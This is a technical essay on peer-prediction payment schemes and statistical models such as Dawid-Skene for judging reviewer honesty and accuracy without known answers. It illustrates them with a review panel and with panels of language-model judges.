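Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings extended the approach to questions with more than two answers. Kong and Schoenebeck note that the work that removed the truth serum's need for large crowds didn't analyse the dishonest equilibria, so it doesn't show whether a small panel could earn more by colluding.

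Jakša Cvitanić and colleagues proposed another variation, choice-matching, in 2019. Respondents answer the question that nobody can check, along with a second question whose answers can be scored for accuracy. Those who give the same answer to the first question form a group. Each respondent is paid partly for her own accuracy on the second question and partly for her group's average accuracy.

On the panel, the second question could be what share of reviewers will flag the ruling. A reviewer who has found a fault expects the answer to be 21%, and she expects others who found one to make the same forecast. She thinks these reviewers are better informed than the rest, so she flags the ruling to be grouped with them.

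Choice-matching depends on a reliable link between the two questions. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw by Zawojska and Krawczyk, who asked residents how much they would pay for new solar panels and matched them on how much they would spend on reforestation. Only 54% of the people surveyed thought that people who would pay more for one would also pay more for the other, and 25% thought they would pay less. Choice-matching raised the amounts people said they would pay for the panels, but nobody knows whether it made them more honest. Participants also rated their understanding of the task lower with choice-matching.

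Bets are easier to explain. In a Bayesian market, which the economist Aurélien Baillon proposed in 2017, people buy or sell an asset whose value depends on how many others buy. Suppose the payer sets a price of 8.5 cents and pays buyers one cent for each percentage point of the panel that buys. A reviewer who has found a fault expects the asset to be worth 21 cents, so she buys, which takes the place of flagging the fault. One who has found none expects it to be worth 7 cents, so she sells. Peker's *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* describes a version, also called peer betting, in which people first decide whether to put effort into getting information.

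The payer doesn't need to know the error rates exactly, but he must choose a price between the two expected values. He also has to guard against collusion. If he accepts every trade at 8.5 cents and everyone buys without reading, the asset is worth a dollar and each reviewer gains 91.5 cents, compared with about 2 cents on average for honest reviewers.

### What the experiments tested

Participants in truth-serum experiments rarely see the scoring formula. Most experimenters have followed Prelec's suggestion to leave it out and assure people that they will earn the most by telling the truth.

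Weaver and Prelec (2013) used this approach in most of their five experiments. They gave people lists of items such as brand names, scientific terms and historical figures, and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. People who received the assurance and a truth-serum payment claimed to recognise fewer items than people on a flat fee, and were better at spotting the invented ones. In some experiments, Weaver and Prelec also paid a small sum for every item a person claimed to recognise. This led people on a flat fee to claim many more invented items, but the assurance almost entirely removed the effect.

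They also asked participants how much of their earnings they would donate. Barrage and Lee had asked a similar question in 2010, when they had students vote on whether to fund a public good. Both experiments compared real decisions with hypothetical ones:

| | Real decision | Hypothetical | Hypothetical, with truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec: share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
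| Barrage and Lee: share voting to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

In Barrage and Lee's study, warning people about the tendency to exaggerate their generosity worked as well as the truth serum. The truth serum affected only women and people with no experience of such experiments.

Lehmann objects that these experiments test what he calls the "intimidation method". The treated groups received an assurance as well as a different payment, so comparing them with a group paid a flat fee can't show which made the difference. If people believe the assurance, it should work just as well when the experimenter never calculates a score. Lehmann compares it to an old psychology technique in which researchers told participants that a machine could detect their lies. He accepts that the assurance works. In one study of how well people judged the quality of online content, it improved accuracy more than a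 proper scoring rule did.

Evidence for his objection comes from Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. They asked online workers to flip coins and roll dice and report the results, and paid extra for heads and high numbers. One group read that researchers at MIT had developed an algorithm for detecting truthfulness, and that the top third of scorers would each receive a $0.50 bonus. A second group read the same message and also saw their scores after each report. The message reduced lying, and seeing the scores reduced it only a little more.

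The truth serum gives people almost no reason to be honest in this experiment, because a person whose coin lands heads learns nothing about other people's coins. If everyone is honest and forecasts 50% heads, "heads" and "tails" both score zero. The improvement that Frank and colleagues found must therefore have come largely from the message.

Weaver and Prelec's third experiment does escape the objection, because they told participants nothing about honesty and only showed them their scores as they went along. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey progressed, which suggests that they learned from the payments. This is encouraging for a standing panel, whose members would see their pay on hundreds of rulings. But the result may not carry over to reviewing, because a person either recognises a brand name or doesn't, while a careful reviewer can honestly miss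 a fault and lose money for it.

The assurance that honesty scores best may also be false, because under the truth serum this holds only if the others are honest and the assumptions are correct. Lehmann points to a survey of energy experts who forecast changes in Australian oil prices. Experts who predicted a rise of 11% to 25%, or of more than 50%, received high scores, while those who predicted a rise of 26% to 50% received negative ones. An expert who expected a rise in that middle range would have scored higher by lying.

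Results on questions without an agreed answer are mixed. Lehmann describes an experiment by the philosopher Philipp Schoenegger in which the assurance and payment changed people's responses to four of seven philosophical questions. A follow-up with different questions found no effect. Baillon and colleagues found no difference when they asked people about their health, well-being and language skills, though the truth serum slightly reduced people's tendency to accept a preselected answer.

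Peer betting has also passed a more direct test. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee fully explained the payments to participants without hinting that honesty would earn them more. Participants had to decide which of two boxes of blue and yellow marbles was the "true" one. They could draw marbles from the true box before choosing, but each draw required an extra, unpaid task. People who bet on one another's answers did significantly more of this extra work than people paid a flat fee, though less than people who bet on the actual answer. The extra work made their answers more accurate.

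In a second study, peer betting led 10% more people to admit breaking safety guidance on infectious disease, though participants said they understood the task less well. A separate study of the closely related Bayesian market found no effect on honesty, and Lehmann says further research is needed to explain the difference.

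## Can comparing many rulings make honesty the best-paid strategy?

In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues prefer payment rules that need only the reviewers' answers, because collecting forecasts from every reviewer is cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities. Dasgupta and Ghosh had already found such a rule for yes-or-no questions, which works when each reviewer judges several rulings.

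Two reviewers who pass everything unread agree on every ruling. But the first one's report on ruling 12 also matches the second one's report on ruling 40, which has nothing to do with careful reading. Careful reviewers agree more often about the same ruling than about two different ones, so the payer can pay for the difference:

1. He picks a ruling that both reviewers judged, and gives each of them a point if their reports match.
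2. He picks one other ruling from each reviewer's pile, and takes a point away if those two reports match.

On the panel, honest reviewers agree on 80.6% of the rulings they share. When two of them judge different rulings, both flag with probability 0.17² and both pass with probability 0.83², so their reports match 71.8% of the time. Their average score is the difference, 0.088. Reviewers who pass everything always score zero, because they gain a point for matching on the shared ruling and lose it for matching on the different ones. Reviewers who flag 17% of rulings at random also average zero.

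Suppose a reviewer has found a fault and her peers are honest. If she flags the ruling, her report has a 43% chance of a match in step 1. The payer also uses that report once in step 2, where it has a 17% chance of matching. Flagging is therefore worth 0.43 − 0.17 = 0.26 points, and passing is worth −0.26. If she has found no fault, passing is worth 0.05 and flagging −0.05. She should flag whenever she thinks her peer is more likely to flag this ruling than to flag an average ruling. That threshold is 17%, compared with 50% under output agreement and 27% under the peer-prediction table. The payer doesn't have to calculate it.

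To cover $5 of reading time, he must pay about $57 per point. An honest reviewer would then owe $57 on roughly one ruling in seven. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a point to every payment so that nobody owes money, but this would raise the average cost from $5 to $62 per report. Averaging step 2 over all the reviewers' other rulings costs less and makes the payments less erratic.

The average score also shrinks as unfaithful rulings become rarer. If only 1% were unfaithful, honest reviewers would average 0.0097 points, and the payer would need to pay about $515 per point.

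### Which strategies honesty beats

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that reading carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any reviewer more. Reviewers who all swap the labels earn as much as honest ones, but Dasgupta and Ghosh think this strategy is too unnatural and risky to arise in practice. Their proof assumes that reviewers are right more than half the time. Shnayder and colleagues' shorter proof assumes only that reviewers' signals are positively correlated, so it also covers the subtle faults that 60% of careful reviewers miss.

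This improves on Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's payment, under which a panel could raise everyone's pay by passing everything. At $100 per point, honest reviewers keep $3.82 per ruling after the cost of reading, and reviewers who pass everything get nothing.

Passing everything is still an equilibrium. If nobody else reads, a reviewer who reads spends $5 worth of time and still averages zero points. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that even a small chance of being paired with a trusted reviewer, who always reads and reports honestly, removes these equilibria if the pay is high enough. The pay may have to be very high, because with one trusted peer in 20, reading earns only 0.0044 points when the rest don't read, so the payer must offer more than $1,100 per point.

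The proof that honesty pays best also assumes that the rulings look alike before anyone reads them, and that each reviewer treats all of hers the same way. Suppose reviewers agreed to flag every second ruling on a common list. They would always match on the same ruling but only half the time on different ones, for a score of 0.5. Shnayder and colleagues prevent this by showing each reviewer the rulings in a different random order. Shuffling doesn't help if the rulings differ visibly, because reviewers could all flag the long ones and outscore honest colleagues.

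### More than two answers

The same payment can fail to make honesty the best-paid strategy when reviewers choose among three or more grades. Suppose they grade 70% of rulings "faithful", 20% "doubtful" and 10% "unfaithful". The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often two honest reviewers give each pair of grades when they grade the same ruling than when they grade two different rulings.

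| | Faithful | Doubtful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | +11 | −6 | −5 |
| **Doubtful** | −6 | +4 | +2 |
| **Unfaithful** | −5 | +2 | +3 |

If the payer counts only identical grades as a match, honest reviewers score the sum of the diagonal, 0.18. But when one reviewer finds a ruling doubtful, her peer is more likely than usual to find it unfaithful. If both reviewers write "unfaithful" for doubtful rulings as well as unfaithful ones, they also collect the two +2 entries and score 0.22, though the payer can no longer tell the two kinds of ruling apart.

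Shnayder and colleagues' solution, Correlated Agreement, counts two grades as a match whenever their entry in the table is positive, so the payer needs to know only the signs of the entries. Honest reviewers then score 0.22, the sum of all the positive entries, and no strategy scores higher. Every row adds up to zero, so a reviewer who ignores the ruling scores zero on average, whatever her peer does.

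Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. It is weaker than the guarantee for two answers, because other strategies that require reading may pay as much as honesty. In the example, "doubtful" and "unfaithful" have the same pattern of signs, so a reviewer who dislikes conflict can call every unfaithful ruling doubtful without losing pay. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no payment of this type can avoid such ties using only the signs. On a five-point scale where each grade is positively correlated only with itself and its neighbours, the patterns all differ, so a reviewer who merges grades earns less.

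One study measured how often these problems arise in 325,523 grades that students on a large online teaching platform gave each other's work. Plain matching was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. For roughly half of the 104 questions, no two grades had the same pattern. The analysis assumes that the grades reflected what the students thought. None of the students had been paid by Correlated Agreement.

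A payer who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports. He splits the rulings in half and uses the signs from each half to score the other, so no report affects the rule used to score it. Reviewers wouldn't gain from manipulating the signs anyway, because honest reports scored with the true signs give the highest possible score. The number of rulings he needs grows with the cube of the number of grades.

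### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck explain more generally why such payments work. They propose paying each reviewer the mutual information between her reports and a peer's. The standard version, due to Claude Shannon, measures how far two reports are from being independent. If p(x, y) is the probability that the first reviewer reports x and the second reports y, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each report on its own, the mutual information is

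I = Σ p(x, y) ln [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum covers every pair of reports. It is zero if the reports are independent and positive otherwise. For two honest reviewers on the panel, it is about 0.040.

A reviewer turns her signal into a report without seeing her peer's report. She can throw information away or add noise, but she can't add any information about her peer's report that her signal didn't already contain. This is called the data-processing inequality. For example, if a careful reviewer suppresses half of her flags at random to avoid trouble, the mutual information falls from 0.040 to 0.018.

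The inequality holds whatever the peer does, so honesty is a best strategy even against dishonest colleagues. Kong and Schoenebeck call such a payment dominantly truthful. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment isn't dominantly truthful, because an honest reviewer whose peer swaps the labels scores −0.088 and would do better to swap them too. Under the mutual-information payment, she still earns 0.040 by being honest, because swapping labels doesn't change the mutual information. A flat fee would also make honesty a best strategy, so *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) also requires honesty to pay strictly more than uninformative reports when others are honest.

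Other measures of dependence also satisfy the inequality. One is half the sum of the absolute differences between p(x, y) and p(x)p(y). For the panel, this is 0.088, the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. Kong and Schoenebeck show that their framework also covers the original peer-prediction payment and the Bayesian truth serum.

But the payer doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate them from the reports. Kong and Schoenebeck's strongest guarantees assume an unlimited supply of questions. With a fixed number of rulings, no formula estimates Shannon's measure correctly on average, because the measure contains a logarithm.

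### Getting by with four rulings

Yuqing Kong solved this problem in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) with a measure based on the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For two possible reports, the determinant is the probability that both flag times the probability that neither does, minus the product of the two probabilities of disagreement:

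0.073 × 0.733 − 0.097 × 0.097 = 0.044.

The determinant of the matrix of joint report probabilities is zero when the reports are independent, and its absolute value satisfies the data-processing inequality. Its square contains no logarithm, so the payer can estimate it without bias from a few rulings.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which two reviewers judge the same four rulings. The payer splits the rulings into two pairs. If each reviewer flags exactly one ruling in a pair, the pair scores +1 when they flag the same ruling and −1 when they flag different ones. Otherwise, it scores 0. The payment is the product of the two scores. If one reviewer swaps the labels on all four rulings, both scores change sign and the product stays the same, so an honest colleague doesn't lose any payment.

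For questions with n possible answers, the method needs 2n rulings. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, proved that for yes-or-no reports, no method using a fixed number of rulings can work with fewer than four. With three or fewer, the only payment rule that satisfies the data-processing inequality and pays zero for independent reports is one that always pays zero. With four or five, the determinant payment is the only rule that meets both conditions, up to scale. With six or more, other rules also meet them.

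| Payment | Guarantee for honest reports | What the payer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Best-paid equilibrium, tied with swapped labels | Three rulings, two possible answers |
| Correlated Agreement | Nothing pays more, and uninformative reports pay less | Three rulings and the signs |
| Shannon's mutual information | Best strategy whatever others do | In theory, unlimited rulings |
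| Determinant payment | Best strategy whatever others do | Two rulings per possible answer |

All four guarantees require rulings that look alike in advance, reviewers who treat them alike, and reviewers who care only about their average pay.

### How many rulings a reliable score needs

Four rulings are enough to make the payment correct on average, but any single payment depends mostly on chance. Honest reviewers on the panel average 0.0078 points for a batch of four, so the payer must offer about $2,570 per point to cover $20 of reading. Out of 1,000 batches, about 984 would pay nothing, 12 would pay each reviewer $2,570, and 4 would cost each reviewer $2,570.

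Aznag and colleagues derive the determinant payment with the lowest variance for any fixed number of rulings. They also show that the payer can reduce the variance further by letting the number of rulings vary. Another of their payments, based on the quadratic scoring rule, needs fewer than three rulings on average.

The payer still needs a long record. Suppose he applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's comparison to all the rulings that two reviewers share. By a rough calculation, he needs about 150 shared rulings to tell a careful reviewer from one who flags 17% at random, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. He needs more than 700 to tell a careful reviewer from one who reads only half of her rulings and guesses the rest.

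This matters most when the score itself is a judgment on the reviewer. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) consider students who grade one another's work and receive marks for their grading. They note that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B, even if the average is similar. They want rewards to reflect how good each person's reports were, a property they call measurement integrity. A scheme can reward honesty perfectly on average and still lack this property, as the batches of four do.

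In 2016, Shnayder and colleagues knew of no systematic study of peer prediction in online courses, and mentioned only an on-campus experiment by Goran Radanovic and colleagues. Their own platform data show which rewards would suit the way students grade, but not whether students would grade better if the rewards counted towards their marks.

### Reviewers who care about a threshold

Students usually care about their letter grade, and a reviewer may care mainly about scoring high enough to stay on the panel. Honesty can then be the wrong strategy even if it gives the highest average score.

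*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) describes an example, which pays a reviewer for matching a peer but divides the payment by the answer's frequency. On the panel, a match on "flag" pays 1/0.17, or 5.9 points, and a match on "pass" pays 1/0.83, or 1.2. Against honest peers, an honest reviewer averages 1.31 points and one who always gives the same answer averages 1. But a reviewer who needs the top payment on a single ruling has a better chance if she flags without reading, because she will then match a flag 17% of the time, compared with 7.3% if she is honest.

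In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) look for payments that avoid this. They require that, when a reviewer's peer is honest, honesty give her at least as good a chance of reaching every possible score as any other strategy. She should then be honest whatever she wants the score for, as long as she prefers a higher one. They find that no existing payment meets this requirement without strong assumptions.

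One remedy is a lottery with a single prize, in which a higher score gives the reviewer a better chance of winning. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, where scores range from −1 to 1, an honest reviewer would win 54% of the time and one who never reads would win 50%. A single draw for a hundred rulings therefore barely distinguishes the two. Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by dividing the rulings into groups, holding a draw for each and averaging the results.

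For yes-or-no questions, Zhang and colleagues also propose a payment called enforced agreement. The payer fixes the number of flags in advance, say 17 in every 100 rulings. If a reviewer flags fewer, he changes randomly chosen passes into flags until she has 17, and if she flags more, he does the reverse. He then pays her for agreeing with a peer. A reviewer who passes everything ends up with 17 random flags and agrees with an honest peer 71.8% of the time, so she no longer gains by hiding faults. In their simulations, enforced agreement responded to effort more reliably than the other payments that met their requirement in most settings, even when they set the quota at half without knowing the true rate. With more than two answers, honesty is still best on average, but it is no longer guaranteed to be best for reviewers who care about a threshold.

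### Asking for a ranking

Reviewers usually know more than a yes or no can express. For example, a reviewer may have only a slight misgiving about a ruling. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, she should flag the ruling if the misgiving makes her think her peer is more likely than usual to flag it. A 20% chance is enough if the usual rate is 17%. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* finds that the determinant payment leads to the same cut-offs. The payer may want flags only for clear breaches, but he can't choose the cut-off under either payment.

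In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng, Schoenebeck and Yu ask for a ranking instead. Each reviewer orders a few rulings from most to least faithful, and the payer rewards her for every pair that she and a peer put in the same order. Rewarding agreement works here because neither order is more likely in advance, so there is no popular answer for her to give in place of her own. If she thinks one ruling is more faithful than another, her peer probably does too.

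Chen and colleagues prove that honest ranking also meets Zhang and colleagues' requirement, even if reviewers differ in skill and their private opinions are much richer than a ranking can show. The proof assumes that the items look alike beforehand and that each reviewer is more likely to see any two of them in the right order than in the wrong one. Reviewers must also have no outside order to copy, since they would agree perfectly if they all ranked rulings by case number. In tests on simulated rankings and data on people's sushi preferences, this payment tracked the quality of reports better than the alternatives.

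The method has two drawbacks for the panel. The theory assumes that no two items are equally good, but if rulings are either faithful or unfaithful, 82% of random pairs are tied. A ranking also shows only how rulings compare with each other, not whether any of them is unfaithful. In a batch of five, there is a 59% chance that all are faithful, and the reviewers would still have to put one last.

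## How do statistical models estimate who is right when no answer is known?

Even if a payment makes every reviewer honest, the payer still has to decide which rulings to strike down. The earlier 88% figure, for a ruling flagged by two careful reviewers, depended on knowing the base rate and the reviewers' error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate all of these figures from the reports alone.

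In their data, five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, use the same data to demonstrate their software for fitting the model.

In the model, each ruling has a hidden correct label, and each reviewer has a table of error rates that gives the probability of each report she might make for each correct label. When a reviewer can only flag or pass, her table needs only two numbers, her hit rate and her false-alarm rate. Like the earlier calculations, the model assumes conditional independence.

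Let πₖ be the share of rulings whose correct label is k, and let θⱼ(k, r) be the probability that reviewer j reports r when the correct label is k. If the reviewers' reports on a ruling are r₁, r₂ and so on, the probability that its correct label is k is

πₖ Πⱼ θⱼ(k, rⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ Πⱼ θⱼ(m, rⱼ).

The denominator adds up the same product for every possible label. The formula extends the calculation that gave 88% to any number of reviewers and labels.

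### Estimating labels and error rates in turn

The payer knows neither the correct labels nor how often each reviewer makes mistakes, but he could estimate either one from the other. In the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, he guesses the labels, uses them to estimate the reviewers' error rates, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats.

Suppose reviewers A and B read carefully and, as usual, each catch 80% of the unfaithful rulings and wrongly flag 10% of the faithful ones. Reviewer C skims, so she catches only 50% and wrongly flags 20%. All three judge the same 1,000 rulings, 100 of which are unfaithful. The payer sees only the first three columns of this table. The other three show his estimates of the probability that a ruling is unfaithful.

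| A and B | C | Rulings | Majority vote | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | Flags | 34 | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| Both flag | Passes | 39 | 100% | 83% | 81% |
| One flags | Flags | 48 | 100% | 54% | 32% |
| One flags | Passes | 146 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Neither flags | Flags | 148 | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| Neither flags | Passes | 585 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

1. The payer starts with a majority vote, which makes 121 rulings unfaithful.
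2. He counts each reviewer's reports against these provisional labels. A flagged 97 of the 121 (80%) and 73 of the other 879 (8%), and B did the same. C flagged 82 of the 121 (68%) and 148 of the others (17%).
3. He puts these rates into the formula. For a ruling that C and one careful reviewer flagged, the product is 0.0130 for "unfaithful" and 0.0113 for "faithful", so the probability that it is unfaithful is 54%.
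4. He returns to step 2 and counts again, but each of those 48 rulings now counts as 0.54 of an unfaithful ruling. This lowers C's estimated hit rate from 68% to 56%.

Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure". After dozens of rounds, the estimates settle at 9.7% for the base rate, 81% and 10% for each of A and B, and 50% and 20% for C. They differ slightly from the correct figures because the counts were rounded to whole rulings.

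A majority vote would strike down all 48 rulings in the third row, though only about 16 of them are unfaithful. The fitted model gives C's flags less weight, so it upholds all 48.

The base rate matters a great deal here. *SkillAggregation* (2024), a paper on combining yes-or-no judgments from language models, gives a version of the algorithm that omits the base rate, which in effect treats both labels as equally likely. Even with the correct error rates, that version would label as unfaithful all 146 rulings that only one careful reviewer flagged, although about 130 of them are faithful.

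The method also needs many rulings. Pullin and colleagues note that the standard algorithm often gives error rates of exactly 0% or 100%, as it did in Dawid and Skene's own results. Their software avoids this by adding imaginary evidence. By default, it starts roughly as if each reviewer had already judged eight items of each kind and labelled 60% of them correctly.

In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) compared the Dawid-Skene model with a plain average of ratings from five language models. On 1,600 news summaries, Dawid-Skene's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.555, and the average's was 0.521. With only 50 summaries at a time, the advantage nearly vanished (0.529 and 0.526). Across 30 other panels of five models, also judging 50 items at a time, the plain average did better on all three of Ahn's benchmarks. On a five-point scale, each judge's error table has 25 cells, and 50 items are too few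 to estimate them reliably. In the payer's panel, each reviewer's table has only four cells, but 50 rulings include about five unfaithful ones, so the payer would estimate each reviewer's hit rate from about five cases.

### Why three reviewers can be enough

A and B both flag 7.3% of rulings. If their flags had nothing to do with each other, they would both flag only 2.9% (0.17 × 0.17). The difference, 0.044, is the covariance of their flags. Under conditional independence, it depends on the base rate π and on each reviewer's accuracy a, defined here as her hit rate minus her false-alarm rate:

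π(1 − π) × a₁ × a₂ = 0.09 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.044.

C's accuracy is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the covariance of her flags with A's or B's is 0.09 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.019. If the payer divides the covariance of A and B by that of C and B, B's accuracy and the base rate cancel out, leaving the ratio of A's accuracy to C's, which is 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33. He can therefore compare A and C without knowing any correct answers. To get the actual accuracies and the base rate, he also needs to know how often all three flag the same ruling.

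Three reviewers can give eight combinations of reports, whose frequencies add up to one, so the payer observes seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each reviewer. With two reviewers, the payer would observe only three independent numbers but have five unknowns to estimate. Adding a third reviewer who guesses doesn't help, because her flags have no covariance with anyone else's.

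When there are only two judges, many different sets of error rates fit their labels equally well, so the model needs information from elsewhere to choose among them. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) fits a Dawid-Skene model to the labels that two language models gave to programmers' comments. It starts the algorithm from 400 human labels and assumes that the language models are usually right, and these choices largely determine the result.

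### Estimates that fit perfectly and are wrong

Even with three independent reviewers, two sets of estimates fit the panel's reports equally well, and collecting more reports cannot show which is right. In the first set, 10% of rulings are unfaithful, and a careful reviewer flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The second set swaps the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful", so 90% of rulings are unfaithful, and she flags 10% of those and 80% of the rest.

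The payer must therefore assume that reviewers are better than chance. In practice, an algorithm that starts from a majority vote usually reaches the solution in which they are, and the default in Pullin and colleagues' software also favours that solution. Under conditional independence, the payer needs to know only that one reviewer flags unfaithful rulings more often than faithful ones, and can then work out from the reports which of the others do too.

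Copied reviewers cause a worse problem. Suppose the panel consists of three copies of one AI reviewer, which flags 17% of rulings at random. The copies always agree, so out of 1,000 rulings, 170 get three flags and 830 get none. The model fits these counts perfectly with a base rate of 17%, hit rates of 100% and no false alarms. It therefore rates these random reviewers as flawless and gives every flagged ruling a 100% chance of being unfaithful. The real chance is 10%, the same as for any other ruling.

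Adding one careful reviewer doesn't fix this. She flags 17% of the rulings the copies flag and 17% of those they pass. The best-fitting estimates still rate the copies as flawless and rate her as guessing.

A payer who knows that several reports come from the same source can count them as one. *BayesPath* (2026), which describes an AI system for reading pathology slides, has a single AI observer look at each slide many times. In its version of the Dawid-Skene model, all the looks at a slide together count as one vote. The model estimated the observer's error table without using any labels. A comparison with the correct table showed that the estimate had identified the observer's main mistakes, such as reading heart tissue as muscle.

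If the payer doesn't know who is copying whom, he can't tell shared knowledge from shared error. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) use the term "correlation collapse" for panels of language models that agree because of a shared bias. They describe the hidden variable in their own statistical model as the panel's consensus rather than the correct answer. They also used a Dawid-Skene model to rank a panel's majority verdicts from most to least certain. In a test of whether six language models could spot made-up information, the majority was wrong on 19% of all items and on 12% of the half that the Dawid-Skene model rated most certain.

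### What the payer can know without independence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if reviewers' errors may depend on each other in any way, the reports alone give no information about the base rate. The panel's reports could follow the same pattern whether a ruling is faithful or unfaithful. Any mixture of the two kinds of ruling would then produce the reports that the payer sees, so the base rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

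Assuming that unfaithful rulings attract at least as many flags as faithful ones doesn't help, because both could still attract the same number. Collecting more reports doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues prove that a 95% confidence interval for the base rate that is valid in every case must run from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

The payer can narrow the range if he has reliable outside evidence about a reviewer's error rates. Suppose he knows that she catches at least a share a of the unfaithful rulings and passes at least a share b of the faithful ones. If she flags a share w of all rulings, the base rate must lie between

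(w + b − 1) / b and w / a,

with the lower limit set to zero if it is negative and the upper limit to one if it is greater than one.

For a careful reviewer on the panel, w is 0.17, a is 0.8 and b is 0.9. The base rate is highest if all her flags are correct, which gives 0.17 / 0.8, or 21%. It is lowest if she catches every unfaithful ruling and wrongly flags 10% of the faithful ones, which gives 0.07 / 0.9, or 7.8%. The true base rate, 10%, is inside this range, and the calculation requires no assumption about other reviewers.

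He can narrow the range further by checking how often two reviewers flag the same ruling. They both flag 7.3% of all rulings. If he learns that they both flag at least 64% of unfaithful rulings and at most 1% of faithful ones, the upper limit on the share of unfaithful rulings falls to 11.4%. Recording which reviewer flagged each ruling also helps. When Chen and colleagues used three language models to label toxic text, keeping each model's answers separate made the range about half as wide as counting votes alone.

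Logic alone also limits how accurate two reviewers can be. If they disagree about a ruling, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least their rate of disagreement. Two careful reviewers on the panel disagree on 19.4% of rulings, and each is wrong on 11%. Their error rates add up to 22%, which is more than 19.4% because they are sometimes both wrong about the same ruling.

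*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm for inaccurate judges. The payer first sets the accuracy the judges need. A program then goes through every possible number of correct answers of each kind and checks whether all the judges could meet that requirement. If none of these possibilities allows it, at least one judge falls short.

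The paper's example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers. Two graders said which answer in each pair was better, or called it a tie. They gave the following verdicts:

| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Grader 2 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose both graders must get at least 70% of each kind of pair right. Grader 1 chose the second answer only 10 times, so the second answer can be better in at most 14 pairs. Grader 2 chose the first answer four times and called three ties, so the first answer can be better in at most five pairs, and at most four can be ties. These limits add up to only 23 of the 25 pairs, so at least one grader must have got less than 70% of some kind of pair right.

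Corrada-Emmanuel sets the requirement at 50% and reports that the alarm goes off, but the published counts don't support this. If Grader 2 were right about every pair, Grader 1 would still be right about 75% of the pairs in which the first answer was better, 56% of those in which the second was better, and all of the ties. Both graders could therefore meet the requirement, so the alarm should not have gone off. The method is sound, but at 50% it would have missed a real failure, because both graders scored below 50% on one kind of pair when judged against human experts.

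The alarm can't show which judge is at fault, and agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, since reviewers who pass everything unread never disagree. If each reviewer on the panel had to be right 90% of the time, the alarm wouldn't go off, because two reviewers who meet that requirement can disagree on up to 20% of rulings. Yet both careful reviewers miss the requirement, since they are right only 89% of the time.

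### Estimating how often juries are wrong

The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson applied this kind of reasoning to courts in an analysis of jury errors published in 1837. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, explains that Poisson counted a conviction as correct if the evidence met the legal standard, whether or not the defendant had committed the crime. Spencer also considers a second definition, under which a verdict is correct if an observer with perfect information would have reached it.

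Spencer used two American studies in which judges said how they would have decided cases that juries were deciding. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel collected more than 3,500 such cases in the 1950s, and judge and jury agreed in 80% of them. The National Center for State Courts studied 290 trials in four places in 2000 and 2001, and found 77% agreement. If judges and juries had convicted at the same rates but decided independently, they would have agreed in 62% of cases in both studies. These figures exclude trials with hung juries.

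Suppose judge and jury are each right with probability p and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is p² + (1 − p)². If that rate is c, then

p = ½ (1 + √(2c − 1)).

This gives an accuracy of 89% for the older cases and 87% for the newer ones. The equation has a second solution, in which juries are right only 11% and 13% of the time, respectively. This is the label-swapping problem again, and Spencer chooses the higher figure for each set of cases.

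He argues that these estimates are probably too high. Judge and jury hear the same evidence, so misleading testimony may fool both, and they will sometimes agree on the wrong verdict. Judges are also probably a little more accurate than juries. If judges were right 10 percentage points more often, the estimates for juries would fall to 84% and 82%.

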